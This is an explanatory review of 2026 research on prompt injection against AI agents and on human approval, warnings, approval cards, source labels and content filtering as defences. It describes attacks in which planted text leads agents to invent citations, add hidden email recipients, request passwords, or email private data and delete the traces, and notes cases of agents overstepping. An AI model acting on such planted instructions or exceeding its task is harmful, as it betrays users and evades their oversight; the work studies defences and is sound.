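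Each participant did three of nine tasks in a simulated workspace with the help of an agent. One task was to choose the best candidate from a set of CVs, and another was to prepare a medical report from a patient's questionnaire. The researchers had manipulated the agent in all nine tasks. In five, they hid text in material the agent read, such as a CV or a web page. In the other four, they tampered with the agent's memory or the description of one of its tools. The manipulation worked in 98.9% of trial runs with GPT-4o, the model used in the study.

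Afterwards, participants said whether anything about the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, a generous standard.

Every participant also got one of three warnings. Some saw a single notice at the start, which only 24% of them seem to have registered. Others saw a small icon and a warning next to each of the agent's replies. The rest had to acknowledge a dialog that interrupted their work when the agent produced something suspicious.

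| Warning | Noticed something odd | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time notice | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Constant reminder | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Far fewer people could say what was wrong. With the one-time notice, 2.7% correctly described the attack. With the interrupting alert, the figure was apparently 17.2%. (The paper calls both numbers perception rates at one point, but its conclusion uses the 2.7% for correct identification.)

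Many participants said they had been concentrating on the task. One had checked the agent's first few results, found them right, and so trusted the rest. People who had felt confident beforehand about spotting problems with AI did no better than people who hadn't.

Technical professionals did slightly worse than everybody else under all three warnings. In a task where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of them noticed anything, while 8.1% of the others did. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of an agent's output but trust its inner workings. That may be right, but a gap of three or four percentage points could easily be chance in a study of this size. The data better support the weaker claim that technical expertise didn't help.

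### Tasks that are easy or hard to check

The interrupting alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. The table shows the share of people who noticed something odd in each of the four tasks that Li and colleagues contrast.

| What the manipulated agent did | One-time notice | Interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
| Put an odd foreign spelling in a cover letter | 6.3% | 40% |
| Answered a question with invented citations | 9.8% | 50% |
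| Overstated one company's fare in a comparison of rides | 7.9% | 15% |
| Emailed private details to an outsider and deleted the traces | 9.3% | 15% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort that checking takes. Someone who stops to look at a cover letter can see the strange word at once, but a false fare looks like any other until the user looks it up elsewhere. They conclude that a good warning has to interrupt people and give them something they can check easily.

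This is plausible, though only about 20 people did each task with the interrupting alert, so the 50% is about ten people and the 15% about three. Another reason the email task was hard is that the agent had deleted the evidence.

By this standard, the false sign-in notice from the coffee-machine example is fairly easy to check, because the user can open the shop in another tab and see whether it shows prices without a login. But users need a reason to check, and the software may not give them one. The alert in HAT-Lab appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, and a product would have to detect suspicious output by itself. Since false and genuine sign-in notices can be identical, the product would probably have to warn about most genuine ones too.

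### What the percentages count

The paper gives two sets of group sizes. Its method section describes random assignment to balanced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, in the order of the warnings above. Its results table lists 183, 60 and 60. Both sets add up to 303, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The published percentages fit the second set if each person is counted three times, once per task. 8.6% can't be a share of 183 people, because 15 people would be 8.2% and 16 would be 8.7%. But 183 people did 549 tasks, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. The rates for technical professionals and other participants correspond to 14 of 207 tasks and 33 of 342, and those counts also add up to 47. The numbers for the other two warnings also match exactly.

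The paper says that only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, but that figure is probably the share of tasks. Elsewhere the paper counts 85 of the 303 participants, or 28%, as having perceived an attack, presumably in at least one of their three tasks. The 28% figure covers all three warnings. Most participants still noticed no attack, but a real user also meets an agent's mistakes more than once, and is more likely to notice at least one of several than any particular one.

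The comparison between warnings may also be unreliable, because random assignment with equal odds would almost never produce groups of 183, 60 and 60. If the researchers recruited more people for one group at a different time, those people may have differed from the others in a relevant way. Even if the groups were comparable, the difference between 20% and 25% is too small to show that the interrupting alert worked better than the constant reminder. The gap between the one-time notice and the two stronger warnings is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

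### Warnings that raised trust

Participants who missed the attack often trusted AI systems more after the experiment than before. The increase tended to be larger among those who had seen the constant reminder or the interrupting alert. Li and colleagues quote participants who took the warnings as a sign of a well-made system. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

This is fairly reasonable from the participant's point of view. When a dialog prompts them to look closely and they see nothing wrong, they conclude that the system checks for problems and that this was a false alarm. They then trust the next output more. An agent's approval request might have the same effect, because an agent that stops to ask seems careful.

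However, the comparison doesn't prove that the warnings caused the extra trust. The stronger warnings helped some participants notice the attack, and those participants tended to be more skeptical from the start, so the people who still missed it were probably more trusting on average. To separate the two explanations, Li and colleagues would need to compare everyone who saw each warning, whether or not they noticed the attack.

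### Applying HAT-Lab to relayed requests

None of the nine tasks in HAT-Lab has the agent ask for a password, a payment or an approval. In most of them, the agent produces bad work and the participant accepts it. HAT-Lab therefore doesn't directly test how people respond to a relayed request, and the real rate could be higher or lower than its results suggest.

People might be more careful about a request for a password than about a slightly wrong fare, because banks and employers have warned them about such requests for years. But nothing about a sign-in request looks wrong in itself, whereas a German spelling in an English cover letter does.

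Noticing something odd is also not the same as refusing to comply. Someone can feel uneasy and still type a password into a chat to get the task done, or decline without having noticed anything odd. The participants were also playing roles, such as a project manager, with no money or accounts of their own at risk. An old experiment on bank websites suggests that role-playing affects how people behave.

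### What browser warnings taught

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues asked 67 bank customers to do ordinary online banking while the signs of a secure connection disappeared one by one (*The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, 2007). When the researchers removed the browser's signs of encryption, nobody withheld their password. They then removed the picture customers had chosen to help them recognize the bank's real site, and 23 of the 25 people using their own accounts still logged in. People playing a role with a made-up account behaved less securely than those using their own, so HAT-Lab may make people look somewhat more careless than they are.

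The best-known of these indicators, the lock icon, showed that the connection was encrypted, but a dishonest site could have it too. Google replaced it in Chrome in 2023, after finding in its own research that only 11% of participants understood precisely what it meant. Li and colleagues cite the lock icon as a precedent for their constant reminder.

Warnings that block the page have worked much better. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) used data from more than 25 million warnings shown by Firefox and Chrome. People continued past about a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past a third of Firefox's warnings about faulty encryption, but 70.2% of Chrome's. The design of a warning evidently matters, and how often it is right probably matters too. Phishing warnings usually concern dangerous sites, while encryption warnings often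 result from misconfigured servers.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that people pay less attention to a security warning the more often they see it. It also cites studies in which Android users paid limited attention to apps' permission requests and understood them poorly. Agents' approval requests are more like those permission requests than like phishing warnings, because they appear often and are nearly always harmless.

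### How often people approve

The best usage data come from coding agents, which write and run software for developers and often ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

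Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate that many users click through by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone can't prove it, because even a careful person would approve nearly every request if nearly every request were fine. Automated reviewers, which don't get tired, approve requests at similar rates. OpenAI reports that its reviewer approved 99.1% of requests by its coding agent, Codex, to act outside a restricted environment, in a comparison with requests that users had approved. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the reviewer in the coding tool Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it checks.

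Planting a request that people ought to refuse gives a better measure of whether they notice. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session, but about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

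This is the strongest evidence that people approve agents' requests carelessly, though it probably overstates the problem. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making its automated reviewer the default. The fall from 17% to 5% fits what is known about warning fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose when to show the dangerous prompt at random, and people who get through 50 prompts in a session may simply click faster than others.

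*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found similar inattention among developers. Of the 203 it surveyed, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high, 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, compared with 43% among the rest, and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. Similarly, HAT-Lab participants rated the medical task as the most serious one but noticed the attack in it only 7.3% of the time.

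In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, so people are probably less careful in practice.

People who stop approving each action can still supervise an agent. Anthropic found, according to The Decoder, that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This might work when a coding agent is heading in the wrong direction, but it offers less protection when an agent relays a web page's request for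 a password, because the harm is done as soon as the user types it.

### When people are a useful check

In one experiment, people stopped more than half of the actions they should have stopped. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond those tasks.

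The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the necessary actions. Only 21% let the assistant post publicly that the user was traveling, and about a third let it read bank transactions or buy a lounge pass.

The same behavior could look careless in a company's usage data. Suppose that only one request in 100 went too far, instead of seven in 18, and that people responded to each kind of request as they did in this study. Their overall approval rate would be

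0.99 × 94.1% + 0.01 × 40.4% ≈ 93.6%,

which is very close to the 93% that Anthropic first reported for Claude Code. People would probably pay less attention if overreach were that rare, so this isn't a prediction. But an approval rate above 90% is compatible with stopping most of the bad requests, and also with stopping almost none.

The studies differ in many ways, so it is hard to say exactly why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers, but one likely reason is the wording. Yan described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved, while the testers saw commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found 31 cases in which the prompt showed a command but not what it would do. A routine-looking command can run a script that does almost anything, and users can't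 tell what the script does from the command alone. In another 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, so they weren't asked.

Yan's participants also knew what the assistant was supposed to be doing, so they could compare each request with that. Comparison seems to help developers as well. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected the exact changes an agent had made to their code were less likely to approve several types of risky action. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63.6% said they look more closely at a request they didn't expect.

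The number of requests probably mattered too. Participants made 18 decisions in about 11 minutes, and more than a third of those involved overreach, so habit had little time to set in.

Asking people to set rules in advance didn't help. Another 35 participants first set the assistant's rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" 81% of the time. They then approved 67% of the assistant's overreaching requests, compared with 40% among people who had set no rules. Yan cautions that the two groups didn't see the same requests, because the rules had already settled some of them. People may have taken being asked as proof that their rule was working, much like the HAT-Lab participants who felt safer because of an alert, but the study didn't test this.

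Keeping people involved can also help where software is better on average, because users know better than any reviewer what they have agreed to. In a test on 52 real cases where Claude had overstepped, Anthropic's automated reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic says the reviewer doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

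Participants in Yan's study had some advantages that users lose when an agent relays a web page's request. Every description in the study was true, and no outsider had influenced it. When an agent relays a request, the page may have supplied the explanation. Approval cards that label the source of each detail are meant to give users a reliable description again.

An attacker can also make the request fit the task, so that comparing the two doesn't help people notice it. Yan's participants were worst at stopping the action that seemed most helpful. When the assistant offered to call the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for, 88% let it. A request to sign in so that the agent can finish comparing coffee machines looks much more like that phone call than a public post about the user's travels.

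## Source labels on requests and how they have been tested

The people in Yan's study judged an assistant's requests fairly well, but every description they read was true. Researchers have shown that approval text based on page content can mislead. A more reliable request would take its facts from the action the agent is about to perform and show who supplied each one. Several groups built such requests in 2026, but most tested them on language models or simulated users, not people.

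### Drawing the card from the action

To send an email, an agent issues a tool call, a structured command with fields such as the recipient and subject. An approval card built from those fields doesn't depend on the agent's own description of its action. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built and tested such a card. They took their standard from European payment rules, which require the code a customer enters to be valid only for the amount and payee the customer sees. An approval for an agent should likewise cover one exact action, and an agent under an attacker's control should be unable to produce it.

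Their system puts a gateway, a program on a separate computer, between the agent and its tools. An approval goes through five steps:

1. The agent sends its tool call to the gateway and can add an explanation in its own words.
2. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form, Δ, and computes a digest h = H(Δ), a short code that changes if any part of the call changes. The explanation isn't part of Δ.
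3. A fixed policy allows the call, denies it or requires approval. If the call needs approval, the gateway stores Δ and gives the agent only a reference number.
4. The user opens a page on their phone that comes directly from the gateway. It shows a card drawn from Δ, with the agent's explanation in a collapsed box marked as untrusted.
5. If the user approves, the phone signs a message that contains h, and the gateway runs the stored Δ. If the agent has since submitted a call with a different digest, the gateway refuses it.

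The card lists every recipient in its title, shows invisible characters, and puts any field names the agent chose in a separate section so they can't be mistaken for the gateway's own labels. Of the ten agent frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues examined, only OpenClaw came with a card that shows invisible characters and limits the length of the text.

### Fifteen models as approvers

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, adds a blind copy to another address and leaves it out of its description. An approver who sees only the description has no reason to object, but the card shows both addresses in its title. Kodathala and colleagues gave both versions to 15 current language models, along with the user's original request. All 15 approved the description and refused the card.

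These approvers were models, so the result applies fairly directly to products that let a model approve actions. It doesn't show how often a person would notice the second address, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

The full test had 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. The models refused 30% of the attacks when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the card. Every model improved with the card, and the weakest refused 90%. The low rate without the card was probably due more to the descriptions than to the models. In one case, an attack and a harmless action had word-for-word the same description, so no reader could have told them apart.

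The card also caused false alarms. The models never refused a harmless request when they saw only the description, but they refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the card, with rates for individual models between 0% and 39%. Most of these refusals came from the test's design. The researchers had replaced the text of messages and files with placeholders, and in 88 of the 103 refusals the model objected to a placeholder. Without those, the rate would have been about 2%. A real product would show the real text, but users may still object to harmless details that a vaguer request would have hidden.

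The models also had an easier job than most users, because they had the user's request next to the card and only had to compare the two. The 98% figure is therefore good evidence that the card contains enough information to catch these attacks if someone compares it with the request.

The researchers used simulated approvers to see what happens when nobody does. They made 609 combinations of AgentDojo tasks and injected actions, and in each one had the agent claim that it was only doing the user's task. The table shows how often the attacker's action went through.

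| Simulated approver | Agent's description only | Card with the agent's explanation | Card without the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the request with the task | 54% | 3% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's words | 54% | 54% | 5% |

Marking the explanation as untrusted does not protect an approver who believes it anyway. The 15 language models tested did not behave this way, and removing the explanation changed at most two of any model's 34 decisions. People could behave either way. Leaving out the explanation looks safest on these figures, but it may be the only way users learn why the agent is requesting an action, and the tests didn't measure what users would lose without it.

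The system required a modest number of approvals, averaging 0.75 per task on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, and the simulated approvers never blocked a legitimate action. A shorter card would be quicker to read but appears to be less safe. When the card showed only the payee and the amount, 20% of attacks got past a simulated approver who sometimes overlooks differences, compared with 6% for the full card.

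The phone made no measurable difference. A card drawn by trusted software on the agent's own computer gave the same result as the phone in 137 of 140 comparisons, and the three exceptions involved a separate option for approving similar actions in advance. However, no test let the attacker control what that computer displayed, which is when a phone would be most useful.

### A source for each detail

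The gateway's card shows what will happen, but not whether the user or a web page supplied the recipient. *The Verifiable Action Card* describes a card for browser agents that also shows this. The browser draws the card in a trusted display, a part of its window that neither the page nor the model can write to.

Just before the agent submits a form, sends a message or makes a payment, the browser reads the details from the form itself, including the site that will receive the data, the recipient and the amount. It then looks for the recipient and the amount in what the user typed. The card attributes each one to the user if it appears there, and otherwise to the page. The browser adds a warning if the page supplied an amount or an outside recipient, or if the user had only asked the agent to read something.

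"Deny" is the most prominent button and is selected by default. When every detail comes from the user, a single tap is enough to confirm. Before sending the data, the browser compares it with what the user approved and stops the action if the recipient or amount has changed.

A trusted display prevents a page from altering the real card, but the page can still draw an imitation in its own part of the window, much like the fake ChatGPT update that Check Point demonstrated. Pressing "Approve" on the imitation wouldn't release the agent's action, because the browser would still need an answer on its own card, but a user could still type a password into the imitation.

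The researchers tested the card on 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. They ran 293 trials with five models, 248 of them with two of the models. An attack counted as successful if the test server received the malicious submission.

| | No approval step | Approval text taken from the page | Card with sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 78% | 72% | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 80% | 77% | 78% |
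| Approval requests per legitimate task | 0 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Legitimate tasks wrongly blocked | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The middle column shows that an approval step adds little protection when the page controls its wording. The simulated user answered a question before almost every submission, and most of the attacks still succeeded.

The user in the last column was also simulated, and denied every action that carried a warning. The 0% therefore means that the browser put a warning on every attack it had to stop. It doesn't show that people would heed the warnings. The paper acknowledges this and leaves a test with people to future work.

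In another version of the test, the researchers stopped marking page text as untrusted for the model, and the attacks still failed every time. The browser's own check of the form stopped them, so the protection did not depend on the model understanding the labels.

### When an honest page supplies the detail

The card blocked no legitimate tasks, but the choice of tasks made this almost inevitable. The legitimate pages either involved no outside recipient or named a recipient and amount that the user had already supplied. The test therefore left out ordinary shopping, in which an honest page supplies details that the user doesn't know yet.

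In the earlier example, the user tells the agent to buy the Lento 4 "if it costs less than €150", and the shop charges €129. If the checkout form contains that price, the published rule attributes it to the page, because the user never typed it, and adds a warning. The simulated user would then refuse to buy the right machine from an honest shop at an acceptable price. Someone who asks the agent to "email Sarah" without giving her address would probably see a warning too, because the rule looks for the address or its domain in the instruction.

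Comparing the price with the user's limit would remove one of these false alarms, but not the warning about the payee, because the payee comes from the page in every purchase from an unfamiliar shop. If the same warning appears on honest and dishonest purchases, users will probably learn to click past it.

It would be more useful to check whether this source should be supplying this kind of information. PIPES, the system Kariyappa and colleagues built around the example of the restaurant with the false rating, does roughly this. It checks each piece of a tool's result before the agent reads it, looking for information that doesn't belong there or that contradicts a more trusted source.

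For structured data, the developer describes in advance what each field may contain. A restaurant may use its tags to describe its food but not to state its rating, which the platform sets. For open text, PIPES takes into account what the agent was looking for. If the agent opens an inbox to find a verification code from GitHub, the expected content is a code from GitHub. PIPES identifies the sender from the email program, not from the text of the message. A language model makes the final judgment.

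For the Lento 4, a check like this would accept a price from the shop's own price field and reject one from a customer review. It would spare the user many warnings about honest purchases, but it wouldn't catch a dishonest shop, since any shop is entitled to state its own prices and name its own payee.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES on 360 ordinary tasks and 195 attacks in areas such as deliveries, travel, shopping and software projects. The attacker could rewrite the hostile text up to ten times and see the reasoning of both the agent and PIPES. The attack success rate is the share of attacks in which the agent took the attacker's chosen action within ten attempts.

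PIPES reduced the average success rate of attacks from 84.7% to 2.3% when the agent was Gemma 4 31B, and from 21.6% to 1.1% when it was GPT-5.6 Luna. A second model that reviewed the agent's actions, but didn't check what the agent had read, still let through about 21% of the attacks on Gemma. An approval card has the same weakness, because it can describe the order accurately without showing that the reason for it is false.

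The researchers don't report how often PIPES flagged harmless text, but it doesn't seem to have disrupted much work. The average score on ordinary tasks rose from 90.6% to 92.5% with Gemma and from 84.0% to 86.5% with Luna. The largest drop in any group of tasks was five percentage points, or one task out of 20.

In structured data, PIPES flagged attacks almost entirely because a field contained information outside its role, and rarely only because the field conflicted with a more trusted source. This suggests that naming a source helps people little if they don't know what that source should provide. For example, the label "From the restaurant's tags" would help only a user who knew that tags shouldn't contain ratings.

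In these tests, PIPES deleted whatever it flagged, so the user never had to make a decision but also never learned that a page had attempted an attack. Kariyappa and colleagues mention that it could instead attach a warning or ask the user, but they didn't test either option.

### Do people use the information?

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each volunteer was given one of four screens and made 12 decisions about an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe.

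In the main example, a user wants to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. Text hidden in a vendor's note leads the agent to build the report from the raw invoice rows instead, and the agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary. The request is unsafe only because of where the file's contents came from.

The simplest screen gave a short description of the action, and the second showed its exact details. The third added the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but put the important ones into a single statement with links to the steps it was based on. For example, the statement might say that the attachment contained data from the raw rows and would go to the auditor.

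| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information helped, but people with the fullest screens took about twice as long as those with the short description, found the work more demanding, and refused a few more harmless requests. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the true effect could range from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

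Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Some of these were hard to spot because people had to connect several earlier steps. But in 40 of the 120 unsafe decisions, the problem was visible in the request itself, and people with the best screen still approved seven of those. The language models in the study by Kodathala and colleagues did much better with their card. The two studies used different requests, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that results from model approvers shouldn't replace results from people.

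Real users would probably do worse than these volunteers. The volunteers knew that their job was to review requests, and on average half the requests they saw were unsafe, whereas real users see mostly harmless ones.

Where the label appears may affect whether anybody reads it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of respondents said they skim permission requests, 31.8% said they mainly check the file a request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or the title. These users could miss an accurate source label at the bottom of a request. Users who do read a request may still not understand it. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which code reviewers struggled most with understanding the changes they were reviewing.

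In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) says that an approval request should show the harness's own reason for the request before anything the agent wrote. The harness is the program around a language model that carries out the model's actions. If it has detected something dangerous, the user should learn this before reading the agent's reassuring explanation.

The harness also shouldn't answer a request automatically while the task is running. If the user stops the task, the harness should withdraw any unanswered request so that a late click can't approve it. Both rules keep the user in control, but waiting for an answer can hold up a task for hours if the user overlooks the request. Joshi knew how five harnesses handle unanswered requests, and four of them wait indefinitely.

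According to Joshi, the other drawbacks are an extra line on the card and slower approval on a phone. Approving a flagged request on a phone takes more than one tap, and users can deny a request from a notification on a locked phone but can't approve it. Joshi also once noticed that too many harmless requests pushed someone toward a setting with fewer checks.

The evidence for these rules is thin. Joshi is the only author, and the rules come mainly from building one private harness, Crewroom, and trying out ten others. Automated tests confirmed that Crewroom followed all three rules, but a later self-assessment didn't test them because it used a mode with no approval requests. Joshi didn't measure whether the order of information changes what people approve, or how often the warnings are false alarms.

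Asking for approval less often might make people more careful when a request appears. Kodathala and colleagues simulated users who become more likely to approve with each request. Attacks succeeded in 62% of sessions when the system never asked for approval and in 35% when it always asked. When it asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, but most of those successes were actions that no longer needed approval. How the three approaches rank depends on how quickly the simulated users tire, which the researchers had to assume.

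### Questions with no action behind them

A card can only describe an action with definite details. If a web page's false sign-in notice leads the agent to ask for a password in the chat, there may be no tool call. The gateway then has nothing to build a card from, and the browser's card doesn't appear because the agent isn't submitting anything. *The Verifiable Action Card* acknowledges that the card can't prevent an agent from being misled by what it reads and, for example, giving the user a false summary.

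If the software put a simple label on the chat message instead, information-flow theory shows that the label would end up on nearly everything a browser agent writes. "Partly based on shop.example" would apply to both a helpful price comparison and a request for a password, so it would not help the user tell them apart.

Some questions reach the user without the model rewriting them. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, lets a tool's operator ask the user questions through a form. In a test by Kodathala and colleagues, the standard's software passed on the operator's wording unchanged, and nothing tied the user's answer to a particular action. Because the question arrives separately from the agent's messages, a product could at least label it with the operator's name, so the user would know who was asking, though not whether the question was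 honest.

The user's reply can also lead to a wrong source label. Suppose the agent names a payee it found on a page, and the user repeats the name when approving the payment. Software that searches the user's messages for the payee will then find it and may attribute it to the user. Recording where each detail first appeared could prevent this error, though the user would still have to notice the label. *The Verifiable Action Card* acknowledges that it can't help when somebody has talked the user into giving the instruction, because the details then do come from the user.

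Joshi has a related rule that text from web pages and other agents must never count as the user's consent, so a page can't authorize a payment by stating that the user has already agreed to it. Crewroom passed its tests for this but failed the self-assessment on the rule's other part, which requires the harness to mark all outside text as data. The consent rule doesn't apply when a user reads a misleading question and answers "yes", because that consent is real.

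When a false statement on a page could lead the agent to ask its user a question in the chat, it would be better to catch the statement before the agent reads it. PIPES works at that stage. It could flag the sign-in notice if it appeared in a customer review, because reviewers may describe the coffee machine but have no say over who must sign in to the shop. However, Kariyappa and colleagues didn't test this case, because they measured the agent's actions, not what it asked its users.

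PIPES would also have to tell the review apart from the rest of the page. In the tests, it divided web pages at markers in their code and treated anything it didn't recognize as a single block. On a page without clear markers, a review could be in the same block as the shop's own text, and PIPES would then have to either keep the false notice or delete the shop's text with it.

If the shop is dishonest, even a perfect division of the page doesn't help. The sign-in notice comes from the shop, which decides who has to sign in. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge that PIPES can let a false statement through when it fits where it appears, comes from the expected source and contradicts nothing more reliable. A label naming the shop as the source would be correct, but the user would still have to decide whether to trust the shop with a password.

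## Keeping passwords and payments out of the conversation

Besides labeling requests, designers can keep passwords and card numbers out of the chat. The user then logs in or pays out of band, on a page or device screen that the model can't read or write to. If a product never accepts secrets in the conversation, users also have a simple reason to distrust any message that asks for one.

Standards and product guides have moved in this direction since 2025. They describe what developers should build and what vendors say they have built, but they don't show whether fewer people have their passwords stolen.

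### How the Model Context Protocol's rules changed

The Model Context Protocol connects the program in which the user talks to the agent (the client) to the programs that supply the agent's tools (the servers). Sometimes a server needs something from the user, such as which of two accounts to use. The web-hosting company Vercel points out that without a way to ask, the agent stalls or invents an answer. The protocol's term for a server's question to the user is "elicitation".

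| | June 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client shows which server is asking | Recommended | Required | Required |
| Secrets in a form | Banned, but not defined | Banned and defined | Banned and defined |
| Permitted route for logins and payments | None | A separate web page | A separate web page |
| How the question arrives | As the server's own request | As the server's own request | Inside a reply to the client |
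| Client limits how often servers ask | Recommended | Recommended | No longer listed |

In June 2025, the Model Context Protocol initially banned servers from using elicitation to ask for any sensitive information. But some legitimate servers need a password or an access key to work.

The November revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), defined the forbidden secrets as credentials that grant access or authorize transactions, such as passwords and payment details. A server may still use a form to ask for a name or an email address. For secrets, the revision added "URL mode", which sends the user to a web page. Under the current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), this takes four steps:

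1. The server sends the client a web address and a message explaining why the user should open it.
2. The client shows the full address and asks for the user's consent. It must not load any part of the page before then.
3. The client opens the page in a way that keeps both itself and the model from seeing the page or what the user types.
4. The user logs in or pays. The client knows only that the user agreed to open the page, and the server has to find out whether they finished.

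The third step is hard for a browser agent because it works by looking at pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that two agents could read passwords that the screen showed only as dots, so opening the login page in a tab the agent can see would break the rule. On iPhones, the protocol recommends a component that hides the page from the app and advises against one that doesn't.

In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) restricted servers to asking questions in reply to a client's request, which ties each question to a task in progress. A server may still respond to the user's answer with another question. The Agent Client Protocol adopted the same division between forms and web pages that month, according to its *Elicitation stabilized* (2026).

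The Model Context Protocol's rules also cover one kind of phishing, though not relayed requests. Suppose Alice asks a server to connect to an account on another service, receives a login link, and persuades Bob to open it. Bob logs in on the real site, so checking the page's address would not reveal the attack. He thinks he is connecting his account for his own use, but the server stores access to Bob's account under Alice's name. To prevent this, the server must check that the person who opens the page is the one who started the request.

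### What the server's name leaves out

In the coffee-machine example, suppose the agent reads customer reviews through an honest server called ShopSearch, and one review contains the false sign-in notice. ShopSearch returns the review as an ordinary search result. The model reads it and tells the user they need to sign in again to see prices.

The elicitation rules govern questions from servers, but the model wrote this one as ordinary chat, and ShopSearch sent no elicitation request. The client therefore doesn't have to name a source, offer a way to decline, or open a separate page.

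The label would be of limited use even if something in the review did lead ShopSearch to ask a question. The user would see that the question came from ShopSearch, but not that the reviewer had prompted it. An elicitation contains a message and either the expected format of the answer or a web address, and the protocol doesn't define a field for the page that led to the question.

The ban on secrets in forms also depends on servers following it. Clients must let users decline and should check that answers have the expected format, but no rule requires them to detect forms that ask for passwords.

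Some clients may support forms but not URL mode. A server that needs a password then has no permitted way to ask for it through elicitation, so its developer may be tempted to return an error message about the missing password. The model would probably repeat the message in the chat, and users would get used to seeing legitimate requests for secrets there.

### Logins tied to one site

An out-of-band step hides the password from the model, but the user could still type it into the wrong website. Password managers and passkeys reduce this risk by tying a login to a site's address.

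A password manager saves each password with the address of the site it belongs to, and normally offers to fill it in only when the open page matches that address. If the user has an account at shop.example, the manager offers nothing on a copy of the login page at another address. The missing offer is only a warning, because the user can still copy the password and paste it in.

A passkey replaces the password. When the user creates one, their device makes a pair of keys for that site, gives the site the public key and keeps the private key. At each login, the site sends a random number, called a challenge. The browser adds the address of the page that is actually open. The device usually checks the user's fingerprint, face or PIN, and then computes a signature:

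σ = Sign<sub>sk</sub>(A ∥ H(C))

Here sk is the private key, A includes a digest of the domain the passkey belongs to, and C includes the challenge and the page's real address. H computes a digest, and ∥ joins two pieces of data. The site checks the signature σ with the public key and rejects the login if the challenge or the address is wrong.

A fake login page at another address can't get a usable signature, because the browser won't use the shop's passkey there. The user also can't be tricked into typing the private key into a chat, because they never see it.

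A password typed by hand has none of this protection. In a chat, a password manager can't check the shop's address, because the open page belongs to the assistant. Many sites that accept passkeys also accept a password or a code sent by text message, and a malicious page can request those through the assistant.

Neither tool checks why the user is logging in. If the false notice is in a review on the real shop's website, the user's passkey works as it should and the attacker doesn't learn any secret. But the agent is now signed in to a site where the attacker's text has already influenced it once.

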